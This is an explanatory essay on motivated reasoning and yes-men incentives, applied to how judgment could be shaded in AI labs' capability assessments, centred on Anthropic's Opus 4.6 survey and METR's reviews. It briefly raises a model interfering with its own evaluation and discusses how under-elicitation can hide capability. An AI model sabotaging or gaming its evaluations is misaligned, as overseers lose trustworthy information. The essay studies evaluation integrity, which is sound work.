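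Vague standards make it easier for people to shade a judgment and still believe it is honest. People are more likely to see themselves as above average on traits they can define to suit themselves, such as sensitivity, and they do this less when researchers give them a specific definition. An AI lab's judgment about whether a model could automate research also depends on how people define the standard, more than a score on 50 tasks does.

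Having very little evidence can make shading harder. In several experiments, participants liked a person more if they expected to interact with them. The effect didn't appear in a study where participants knew only trivia about the person, such as preferences in food and colors. Kunda's explanation is that they couldn't use such trivia to justify a favorable impression. Model evaluations rarely provide so little evidence, since repeated runs, transcripts and expert opinions can support more than one plausible interpretation.

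Researchers don't know exactly how much ambiguity people need to shade a judgment they believe is honest. According to Martin's summary of their article on the auditing crisis, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore think very little is enough, so stricter accounting standards probably wouldn't solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic. The auditors in the 2010 experiment worked on cases chosen because the rules were unclear, so their answers don't show what would have happened under clearer rules.

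### Do expertise and professional norms protect people?

One objection is that safety evaluators differ from students giving opinions on the death penalty. Evaluators have technical training, their job is to find problems, and many presumably care about getting the answer right. Kunda reviews considerable evidence that people who want to be accurate think more carefully and show less of several common biases.

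It is less clear what happens when someone wants to be accurate but also hopes for a particular answer. Kunda suspected that trying harder to be accurate might just help people build better justifications for what they wanted to believe, but noted in 1990 that nobody had seriously tested this. A skilled evaluator can think of more reasons to doubt a test than a novice can. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says some studies have found that expert scientists at least sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion.

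The most direct comparison of professions partly supports the objection. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* examined how auditors and salespeople interpret new information once they tentatively prefer one of two options. Both groups bent the information toward the option they already favored, almost as much in professional decisions as in others. Auditors did it significantly less than salespeople, so training in skepticism may help, or auditing may attract more careful people. But telling auditors they would have to justify their decisions, much as they would in a supervisor's review, didn't reduce their distortion.

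Years of experience had no effect on the results of the 2010 auditing experiment. But the auditors averaged only five years on the job, so we can't conclude much about veterans from it.

Professional norms also depend on what happens to people who follow them. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019) replicated an earlier finding that auditors evaluating their staff rewarded those whose skepticism uncovered a misstatement, but penalized those who were appropriately skeptical and found nothing wrong. Junior auditors who go through enough of these reviews may come to feel that some checks aren't worth doing. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment that simulated a meeting at an advertising agency, accountability sometimes led professionals to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate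 information.

### Which results have failed to replicate?

Several well-known findings about accountability and commitment have replicated poorly. In 1992, Simonson and Staw reported that people put less money into a failing project if they had to account for how they made the decision, and tended to put in more if they had to account for the outcome. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate this, which failed. An earlier study had also reported that accountability makes people less averse to losses. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) tested both kinds of accountability in two experiments and found no effect of either.

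The evidence that people put more money into a failing project when they are responsible for the original decision is also weaker than it once looked. The idea goes back to a 1976 study by Staw. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no sign of the effect among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for it. A widely cited study had also reported bias in the information people seek out after a decision goes badly, but Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) didn't find this bias in three experiments.

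These failures are a reason to be cautious about the evaluator who defends on Thursday what they said on Monday. They also make accountability look like a less dependable remedy. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts, whose work resembles risk assessment in some ways, calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends careful field trials before anyone relies on it.

None of these replications repeated Wilks's experiment or tested whether people shift their judgments toward an audience's known views, so they neither confirm nor refute the findings that matter most here. An AI lab could run a version of Wilks's experiment fairly cheaply. It would give two groups of evaluators the same ambiguous test results, tell one group what the executives hoped for before they read the results and the other group afterward, and compare their conclusions.

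## Why do pay and promotion reward agreement, and can a leader correct for it?

Employees can also agree with the boss on purpose, because agreeing helps their careers. A vain boss rewards this for obvious reasons, but economists also have a fairly precise explanation for why a boss who sincerely wants the truth would do the same.

### How a boss who wants the truth pays for agreement

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies firms that rely on a supervisor's subjective judgment of how well someone has worked. Suppose a boss asks an employee to find out how dangerous a product is. Doing this well takes effort the boss can't see, so the boss would like to pay more for accurate answers. But nobody will ever learn the true danger. According to the summary of the model in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, the boss therefore has to reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own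 rough estimate.

Rewarding an employee for estimates close to the boss's works well as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. Both are estimating the same thing, so a careful answer will usually be closer to the boss's estimate than a careless one. Once the employee can learn something about the boss's opinion, though, guessing it pays better than reporting the evidence.

The employee in this example has a reason to conform only because the boss needs some way to reward effort. Neither of them cares whether the product turns out to be safe or dangerous. The boss doesn't enjoy flattery and would prefer to have the evidence.

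### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a simpler model than Prendergast's. An evaluator scores a product's danger, and the company requires extra safeguards for scores of 40 or above. The evaluator's tests give 60. The evaluator guesses from a few remarks in meetings that the boss's estimate is about 20. Before looking into the product, neither had any reason to expect one score over another.

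The weight each number should get depends on its *error variance*, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the thing it estimates. Suppose the tests have an error variance of 1 and the boss's estimate has an error variance of 2, so the boss knows less than the evaluator. The evaluator also reads the boss imperfectly, which adds another 1. Only the ratios between these variances affect the weights. If the tests are typically off by 20 points, a gap of 40 between the two numbers is not unusual.

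An honest evaluator reports their best estimate of how dangerous the product is. The boss's apparent view is some evidence about this, but its error variance is 3, compared with 1 for the tests. Weighting each number in proportion to the inverse of its variance gives the tests a weight of 3/4 and the boss's apparent view a weight of 1/4, so the honest report is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50.

An evaluator who earns more by matching the boss tries to estimate the boss's number. Remarks in meetings are now the better evidence, with an error variance of 1. The tests have an error variance of 3 as a guide to the boss's estimate, because both the tests and the boss may be wrong about the product. The weights therefore swap to 0.25 for the test result of 60 and 0.75 for the 20 suggested by the remarks, so the evaluator reports 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30.

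The honest report would trigger the safeguards, but the conforming one would not. The conforming report of 30 is still ten points above the boss's own estimate, so the boss might mistake it for independent and mildly worrying evidence.

### Can the boss work backward?

Leaders generally know that people tell them what they want to hear, so perhaps they discount what they are told. A boss who knew the evaluator's formula could reverse it by multiplying the report by four and subtracting three times their own estimate. If the boss's estimate really is 20, this gives 4 × 30 − 3 × 20 = 60, which is what the tests found.

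But the evaluator was guessing the boss's estimate. If that estimate is actually 30, the same calculation gives 30, and the boss would conclude that the test results matched their own view when the results actually showed twice as much danger. If the boss's estimate is 10, the calculation gives 90. Reversing the formula triples any error in the evaluator's guess. With an honest report, reversing the corresponding formula would leave the boss off by only about three points in either case.

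| | Honest report | Conforming report |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the tests | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Weight on the boss's apparent view | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Reported score | 50 | 30 |
| Error variance of the test result as the boss reconstructs it | 1.1 | 10 |
| Error variance of the boss's final estimate | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Both variances in the table measure distance from the true danger. Before anyone ran a test, the boss's own estimate had an error variance of 2. Adding the honest report reduces this to 0.7, but adding the conforming report reduces it only to 1.7, even though the boss knows exactly how the evaluator shades. Discounting the conforming report removes its bias, but most of the information is gone. Prendergast also concluded that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized, which makes sense if reports from below carry so little information.

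The boss could instead pay the evaluator according to the corrected figure. The evaluator would still write the same report, because the gap between the corrected figure and the boss's estimate is always four times the original gap.

The correction would work better if the boss's opinion were harder to guess. If the evaluator's guess about the boss had an added variance of 9 instead of 1, the error variance of the reconstructed test result would fall from 10 to 2. At the other extreme, an evaluator who knew the boss's estimate exactly would just report it, and no formula could recover the test result. One objection, from the Overcoming Bias post, is that real bosses surrounded by yes men usually make their opinions clear, which is the opposite of what would help in the model. The post's explanation is that these bosses have bosses too, who think less of managers whose staff disagree with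 them. This is plausible, but the post gives no evidence for it.

Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay. A flat salary removes an evaluator's incentive to guess the boss's view, but it also removes the incentive to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagreed that firms have to choose, showing that in theory a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

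In the worked example, the boss could ask for the test result and the evaluator's guess about the boss's view as separate numbers, combine them using the weights 1/4 and 3/4, and pay the evaluator for how close the combination came. The evaluator could truthfully report 60 and 20 and earn just as much as before. But that would mean telling the boss in writing, "I think you want this to be 20", and I doubt many employees would.

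Promotions also rarely follow a formula. Prendergast and Topel argued in *Favoritism in Organizations* (1993) that firms respond to biased supervisors by tying pay less closely to performance and by using bureaucratic rules to decide rewards. Firms could monitor supervisors' decisions directly, but one problem is that this can create yes men.

### When the evaluator wants a different decision

The evaluator in the example doesn't care what the company does with the score. Real evaluators often do care, if only because their friends have spent a year on the product. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. They showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist and repaired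 it, but the theorem was correct.)

Suppose the danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The leader wants precautions that match the danger, and the evaluator wants them 10 points weaker. If the leader believed exact scores, the evaluator would subtract 10 from each one. The leader would learn to add 10 back, the evaluator would subtract more, and soon exact scores would mean nothing.

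They can still communicate roughly. The evaluator says "low" if the danger is below 70 and "high" if it is above. The leader sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". The evaluator switches at 70 because, at that level of danger, the evaluator would like precautions of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85.

The leader in this case interprets both words correctly and is right on average. But "low" covers both a danger of 5 and a danger of 65, so if the company's threshold is 40, the leader can't tell whether the product has crossed it. With a disagreement of only 1 point, the evaluator could distinguish up to seven ranges, but with a disagreement of 25 points or more, the leader would learn nothing useful from the report. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes, in which people with the same interests can tell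 each other everything and people with directly opposed interests can tell each other nothing.

The model assumes that the sender can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which the receiver can verify information, so the sender can withhold it but can't lie. An evaluator's position falls between the two. Colleagues can look up a test score, and a suspicious leader can ask why one is missing. But they will find it much harder to verify an evaluator's opinion that six grades were doubtful.

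Even an adviser who mostly shares the leader's goals may not recommend what they think is best. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) modeled an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who might reject them all. The adviser sometimes recommends a project that looks better to the decision-maker, although both would be better off with another. Similarly, an evaluator who thinks a product needs a three-month delay might recommend a quick software filter, because the executives would probably accept the filter and refuse the delay.

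### What happens over several layers

In most large organizations, several people stand between whoever runs the tests and whoever makes the decision. The economist Gordon Tullock, who spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, called the distortion of messages passed along such a chain "whispering down the lane". According to an Econlib essay on his book *Bureaucracy*, he thought errors would grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

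*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) argues that reporting errors often lean in one direction, whereas random errors would exaggerate a danger about as often as they hid it. Downs wrote that officials at the top of a hierarchy with many levels may get a picture that is "overly optimistic" and "unduly reflects their own preconceptions and policy desires".

Small changes add up quickly. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a product will cause serious harm. Four reviewers each soften the report in turn, multiplying the odds by 0.7. The estimate falls from 20% to about 15%, then 11%, 8% and 6%. No reviewer lowers the estimate by much more than five percentage points, and each could probably defend the change as a matter of judgment.

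A leader who knew all this could multiply the odds back up, but a leader who receives the 6% figure usually won't know how many reviewers softened it. If none did, the expert's estimate was 6%, and if all four did, it was 20%. A leader who assumes that all four shaded the figure when none of them did will turn an estimate of 20% into 51%. Correcting for shading can therefore encourage it, because reviewers who expect the correction have a reason to soften the estimate, even if they would prefer to be candid, so that the leader doesn't think the danger is greater than they do.

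This arithmetic shows only what could happen. Downs presented his claims as hypotheses, without data, and the role-playing experiments from the 1970s measured only what information people sent up one level. A skeptical reviewer could also raise an estimate that others had lowered. Organizations also have reasons to tolerate layers. According to a later Econlib post on how expert advice gets garbled on its way up, a larger bureaucracy also gathers more information than an individual can. Downs thought leaders needed duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle levels to check for distortion, even though these look inefficient.

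### Does reading the boss pay?

Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tested whether people conform for money and whether managers reward them for it. They put 500 students in Lyon into groups of one manager and three workers. Everyone first rated a painting, a piece of reggae music and two political proposals from 1 to 100. The workers then answered trivia questions. The manager could look at the workers' quiz scores and opinions before giving one worker 10 points and the other two 5 each.

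In one version, workers learned the manager's opinion on a topic and could change their own before the manager saw it. Workers who had started with a different opinion moved closer to the manager's 57% of the time, but only 32% of the time when a random draw decided the payments. Some people evidently like to conform for its own sake, but many conformed to earn points.

Managers did discount agreement when they knew workers could change their opinions. Having the closest opinion to the manager's then raised a worker's chance of the larger payment by 10 percentage points, compared with 22 when opinions couldn't be changed. Managers still rewarded agreement, even though an opinion about reggae doesn't show who did well on a quiz. Of the 71 managers Robin and colleagues could classify, 10 rewarded agreement and ignored the scores. Paying managers according to their workers' scores made them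 care more about performance, but it didn't eliminate the reward for agreement, and workers conformed as much as before. Charging workers a point to change their opinion worked better, raising the share who left it unchanged from 37% to 64%.

A boss judging a risk assessment would probably find agreement harder to ignore than these managers did. If the boss knows something about the subject, an employee who agrees is somewhat more likely to be right. But the students had no professional reputation to protect, and nobody would rely on their opinions about art, music or policy, so they had less reason to resist.

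Evidence from real careers is thinner. The 1972 case study *More on Subjective Executive Appraisal* tested whether executives promote people who resemble them. The subordinates who won promotion didn't necessarily share their superiors' attitudes or background, but they knew their superiors' views significantly better than those who hadn't been considered for promotion. The yes-men model predicts this, since an employee who wants to match the boss's opinion has to know it but doesn't have to hold it. But this was only one case study, and executives may spend more time with employees they already favor, who could learn their views that way.

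Researchers in China have studied a similar skill called *moqi*, an unspoken understanding of what another person expects and intends. Chen and Cole (2022), in *Achieving Mutual Understanding Without Saying a Word*, describe people with moqi as asking themselves what the other person would want them to do and then doing it, which is very close to anticipatory compliance. They don't think moqi is unique to China.

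In *Unspoken yet Understood* (2017), Xingshan Zheng and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure moqi from the subordinate's side. They surveyed hundreds of workers at Chinese firms about moqi and had supervisors rate the workers' performance. Supervisors consistently gave higher ratings to workers who reported more moqi, according to the University of Iowa's *'Moqi' improves communication between worker and manager* (2017). Employees with moqi also received greater rewards, according to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business. Ning Li, one of the researchers, expected moqi to matter much less in American firms, where employees can usually ask what the boss means.

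The supervisors did the rating, so the study can't fully separate good work from work that pleased them. Some of the benefit is probably real. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that leaders and followers with matching levels of moqi coordinated better, and that the followers performed their tasks better as a result. Understanding the boss may even make people more candid. *Does subordinate moqi affect employee voice?* (2023) surveyed 217 pairs of supervisors and subordinates and found that subordinates with more moqi spoke up more, presumably because someone who can tell what the boss wants can also tell when it is safe to disagree.

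### When somebody eventually learns the truth

Prendergast's argument depends on nobody finding out the true value. If the company in the worked example learned the product's real danger a year later and paid the evaluator for having come close to it, the evaluator would do best by reporting 50. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) analyzes a similar case, in which a worker benefits only if the manager's final estimate is close to the truth. The worker then has no reason to imitate the manager. But the manager may still want to withhold information, because a worker who already has it may put less effort into finding more.

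Competition for promotion can also encourage agreement. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins modeled employees who compete for a better job by making investment decisions. In their model, employees become yes men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterward.

*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (Block, 2001) argued that yes men are mainly a problem for governments, because companies that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. This is too optimistic about work that customers never see. Downs excluded large profit-making companies from his definition of a bureau but included departments within them whose output no market can evaluate. A company's sales may show very little about whether its safety team estimated the danger correctly, though they do show whether people like its product.

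Some ambitious employees also have a reason to disagree. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, pointed out that when only the employee knows how good their information is, defying an instruction can make them look talented. In a workplace that admires brilliant contrarians, evaluators could learn to exaggerate their disagreement with the boss, and their reports would be no more reliable than a yes-man's.

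How quickly a risk report can be shown to be right or wrong depends on what it claims. A single launch does little to settle whether the chance of serious harm was 20% or 6%, because the launch would probably go well either way. If the company adds safeguards and nothing bad happens, nobody can easily tell whether the safeguards were necessary. A claim that a product can't do a particular thing is easier to check, because outsiders can try to make the product do it after release. Evaluators should have less to gain from agreeing with the boss about claims like that, as long as the company considers who predicted what when it decides on promotions.

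## How could shading enter an AI lab's capability assessments?

In 2015, intelligence analysts at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about their superiors. They said senior intelligence officials were altering reports on Islamic State to make the American campaign against it look more successful than it was. The commanders who read the reports were also running the campaign, so an analyst could easily guess which conclusions they would prefer. The evidence was also often ambiguous, since there is no exact way to measure how well a war is going.

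Two investigations reached different conclusions. In August 2016, a task force of House Republicans found that the intelligence Central Command's leaders approved was typically more positive than the facts justified and than what other agencies were writing. It also cited a survey in which many analysts reported attempts to distort or suppress their work. In early 2017, the inspector general's office reported that it had found no systematic effort to distort intelligence and could not substantiate the most serious allegation, that officials had falsified it. The office did find that poor management and communication had led many analysts to believe that distortion was happening.

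Both findings could be right, since analysts who believe their leaders want good news may soften a report without any official falsifying it. The survey also recorded only what analysts perceived, and they would have had trouble telling an editor who toned down an alarmist draft for good reasons from one who wanted to please a general.

Capability assessments at AI labs also depend on experts who interpret ambiguous evidence for leaders, and it is fairly obvious what those leaders hope to hear. Anthropic published unusually detailed information about its February 2026 assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody has shown that anyone shaded this assessment, but the published details reveal several places where someone could have.

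### What Anthropic did when its tests stopped working

Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which it defined as the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Automated tests could rule this out for weaker models, because a model that fails at small research tasks can't do all of a researcher's work. But Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model had "roughly reached" the scores that the company had set in advance as the limit for ruling this out by tests alone. The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

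Anthropic asked them whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and *scaffolding* (the software that surrounds a model and organizes its work) would give it a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher in their area. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and the other two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Several had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. In the system card's summary of the results, Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement within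 three months.

That wasn't quite accurate. Anthropic later told the evaluation organization METR that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. The company had counted this person as a no because he or she "was clearly answering something different". METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. METR proposed saying instead that, after the follow-ups, fifteen participants had put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

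The staff who ran the survey had fairly little reason to want a particular result. Crossing the threshold would have required a level of security that the model already had, plus a written case that the risks of the model pursuing its own harmful goals were acceptably low. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, partly to avoid relying on subjective assessments like this one. It also openly said that the model was in a "gray zone" and that the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any previous model.

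The policy in force when Anthropic ran the survey required much less than a pause in AI development, and its staff would have had that policy in mind. Some critics thought that more was at stake. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a pause. If he was right, a yes would have been extremely expensive under those commitments.

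### What was wrong with the survey?

Anthropic also used the survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes in detail how the survey worked, because Anthropic shared the questions.

The least worrying answer participants could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported that 0 of 16 expected the model to replace a researcher. It would have reported the same thing if they had all put the chance at 0.1%. A company that wants to call a risk very low needs to know which of these is closer to the truth.

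Thezvi similarly argued that even a 10% chance should count as crossing the threshold, because Anthropic had to rule it out, not just find it unlikely. This standard is stricter than the survey question, but it fits how Anthropic used the answers. The wide range covered by the lowest answer also makes shading easy. Someone who thought the chance was 55% would only have to lower their estimate by a few points to choose the lowest answer, and readers of the results couldn't distinguish it from a confident no.

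METR also thought that the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a stricter tier of Anthropic's safeguards, and its introduction described it to staff as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" that tier. The most important question was in a table of capabilities that an entry-level researcher would have and "that we don't expect to see" from the model in the next three months.

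The opening seems fairly harmless. It explained why staff's answers mattered without indicating which answer to give, and METR agreed that mentioning the purpose wasn't inappropriate. The table is harder to defend, because its label implied that the model would fall short and prompted staff to say how. In Tetlock's experiments, people who knew their audience's opinion moved toward it as they thought. The label similarly gave staff a fair idea of what the company expected before they answered.

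METR considered these problems minor, along with the small sample and the follow-ups with the five employees. These minor problems included the features of the survey most relevant to shading. METR was more concerned about the wide answer options and about whether staff can judge such things, since its earlier research on software developers had made it doubt that people are well calibrated about how AI affects their work. It called these two issues significant, meaning that they added real uncertainty without changing the report's main conclusion.

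METR recommended that Anthropic add an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more staff, describe what access they had to the model and for how long, and word the questions neutrally. METR suggested tracking other signs of progress as well, such as how efficient the company's algorithms are becoming or how much it spends on different research inputs.

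METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it didn't think the original risk report had shown this. If it had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It agreed partly because of its own tests of the model, and partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic didn't have that evidence from public use when it had to make its decision in February.

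### Checking only the worrying answers

METR worried that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of what people said. Thezvi was more suspicious, and asked in a post whether the follow-ups amounted to reminding those five employees how important it was not to say yes. The post offers no evidence for this beyond Anthropic's description of the process.

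The follow-ups could have lowered the number of yes answers even if no one pressured the employees. Anthropic describes its threshold as very high, and says that a model could do most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks without meeting it. A colleague who accurately explained this to the five employees would have given each of them a good reason to change a yes to a no.

Some of the other eleven may have misunderstood the threshold too. Suppose two of them had imagined something harder than Anthropic meant, and would have answered yes if someone had explained the threshold. If Anthropic had cleared up everyone's misunderstandings, it would have ended with two yeses out of 16. By contacting only the five, it would have ended with none, even if every conversation was fair. The invented evaluator from earlier made the same mistake by checking the 31 tasks the model solved and ignoring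 the failures from the first run.

Anthropic had good reason to contact people who had contradicted themselves. But it contacted all five, when only several of them had done so, and the system card doesn't mention any search for contradictions among the other eleven. Participants estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive. If anyone at the top of that range had also said that the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher, that would have been worth a follow-up too.

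Anthropic published the original split of eleven, three and two, so probably no one was trying to hide the disagreement. But the split appears deep in a document of more than 200 pages, while the summary near the front says that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision, also received a critique from the internal Alignment Stress Testing team, so they may have known much more about the disagreement than someone who read only the summary.

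### How hard did anyone try?

How hard evaluators try to elicit a model's best performance can decide a result before anyone interprets it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a kernel, a small, heavily used piece of code that runs on AI chips. It made the code up to 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and up to 427 times faster with an experimental one.

Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about eight hours of work by a human expert, and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The model therefore appeared capable of a little less than a day's work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's with the experimental one. Both results were above the test's formal threshold of 100.

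This is a real version of the invented evaluator's choice between 52% and 62%, and Anthropic handled it much better. It published both numbers and cited the higher one as a reason to doubt its own conclusion. But if nobody had built the experimental scaffold, Anthropic would have reported 190, the report would still have been true, and no reviewer would have noticed a missing number. An evaluator who hopes for a low score can stop when one appears, and may sincerely think that further work isn't worth the time.

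The staff survey also depended on elicitation, because participants had to guess what the model could do with better tools. METR was especially skeptical that people could do this for a model they had barely used. Thezvi hoped everyone who gave an opinion knew about the experimental scaffold, but the system card doesn't say whether they did. Some participants thought the model might already be close to the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding, so the answers depended heavily on how large an improvement people imagined.

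The survey question asked staff to consider only "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but Anthropic's risk report originally omitted that word. The omission made the result sound slightly stronger than it was, because staff who doubt modest improvements would be enough may think major ones would be. METR considered the omission minor and expected Anthropic to add the word.

Some of Anthropic's testing rules favor higher capability estimates. The company tests several versions of a model during training and counts the highest score. It also runs each of its automated research tests 30 times and usually reports the best result. These rules probably overstate what the model can do in a typical run. They prevent evaluators from choosing a convenient low score after seeing the results, but they don't address experiments that nobody runs.

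Deadlines make the problem worse. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to fix the testing software and analyze results "under time pressure". The company worried that a model with bad intentions could interfere with its own evaluation, though it found no sign of this. A more ordinary danger is that staff with only a few days left may treat faults that make the model look too capable as more urgent than faults that make it look too weak.

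### Compared with what?

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on *power users*, the employees who got the most out of its models. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic reasoned that power users' work may be unusually easy to automate, so surveying only them could give a distorted picture of the whole company. But it acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

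That is a sensible argument, especially for a threshold about replacing researchers across many kinds of work. But Anthropic made the change just as the survey became its main evidence, and the new group could be expected to find the model less impressive. The median participant estimated that the model had increased their productivity by 100%, which Anthropic describes as more modest than the figures from its earlier surveys. Because Anthropic changed the model and the sample at the same time, nobody can tell from the numbers how much each contributed to the difference.

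A trial related to biological weapons had a similar problem. Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and counted the critical failures in their plans. Those who had help from Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for those who used Opus 4.5. In its conclusions, Anthropic says the new model was slightly less helpful than the old one. More than 160 pages later, in the detailed results, it adds that the Opus 4.6 groups had three days to complete the task, one fewer than the Opus 4.5 groups.

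The extra day could easily account for the difference, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model was more helpful. The caveat may have been left out of the conclusions because of shading, or because someone had to summarize a very long document in a hurry. The omission didn't affect the decision, because Anthropic would have become concerned only if the average had fallen below 1.8 failures, and neither model came close to that.

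Anthropic had also changed that threshold. In earlier rounds it had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing capability, but it lowered the figure to 1.8 after further analysis and expert advice. The new threshold may be more realistic, since even one or two critical failures can ruin a plan. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which was on the safe side of both thresholds. If it had averaged 3, it would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and the timing of the change would have looked much worse.

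Later in 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to cause harm, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

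An evaluator who honestly applies the new wording isn't shading anything, because the company's leaders changed the rule openly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi predicts that labs will modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The post accepts that a lab may sometimes have good evidence for loosening its rules, but argues for a much higher bar when a model is about to cross a threshold. The effect on staff could outlast the change itself. Staff who have seen leaders move a threshold may decide that the leaders don't want to hear about the next crossing, and put less effort into finding out whether one has happened. That would be a case of Friedrich's anticipated reactions, but no public evidence shows that it has happened at Anthropic.

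A company also has to decide which danger the threshold should measure. METR objected that ruling out full automation wasn't enough to show that the risk was low. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results, while humans only chose the direction of research, progress could still become dangerously fast. Staff could then truthfully report that the model hadn't replaced an entry-level researcher, and the company's leaders might feel reassured about the pace of progress, even though they had never asked about it.

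### When a result is close to the line

Several of Opus 4.6's scores were so close to a threshold that the wording used to describe them mattered about as much as the numbers.

| Test | Score | Threshold | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems, out of 45 | 21.24 | 22.5 | Below the threshold |
| Second set of AI research tasks | 0.6124 | 0.6 | Surpassing the threshold |
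| Long virology task involving influenza | 0.79 | 0.8 | At the threshold |

Anthropic didn't always choose the more reassuring description. It could have said the influenza score was below the threshold and the research score was roughly level with it. But it had little to lose by being strict about the first and third tests, since it was already applying the associated safeguards. The second test mattered more, because a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out the automation threshold with some confidence.

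A few months later, Anthropic had to describe another figure close to a threshold, and this time more depended on it. By July 2026, its policy had a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects that its models are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is a plausible cause of the difference.

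In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main early indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

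METR was right about the wording, because readers can't tell from "not yet" that the question was close. If an estimate of 1.97 is typically off by about 0.3, and is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high, so it would have put the chance somewhat lower.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models covered by the report were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July 15, the cutoff date for the report's assessment.

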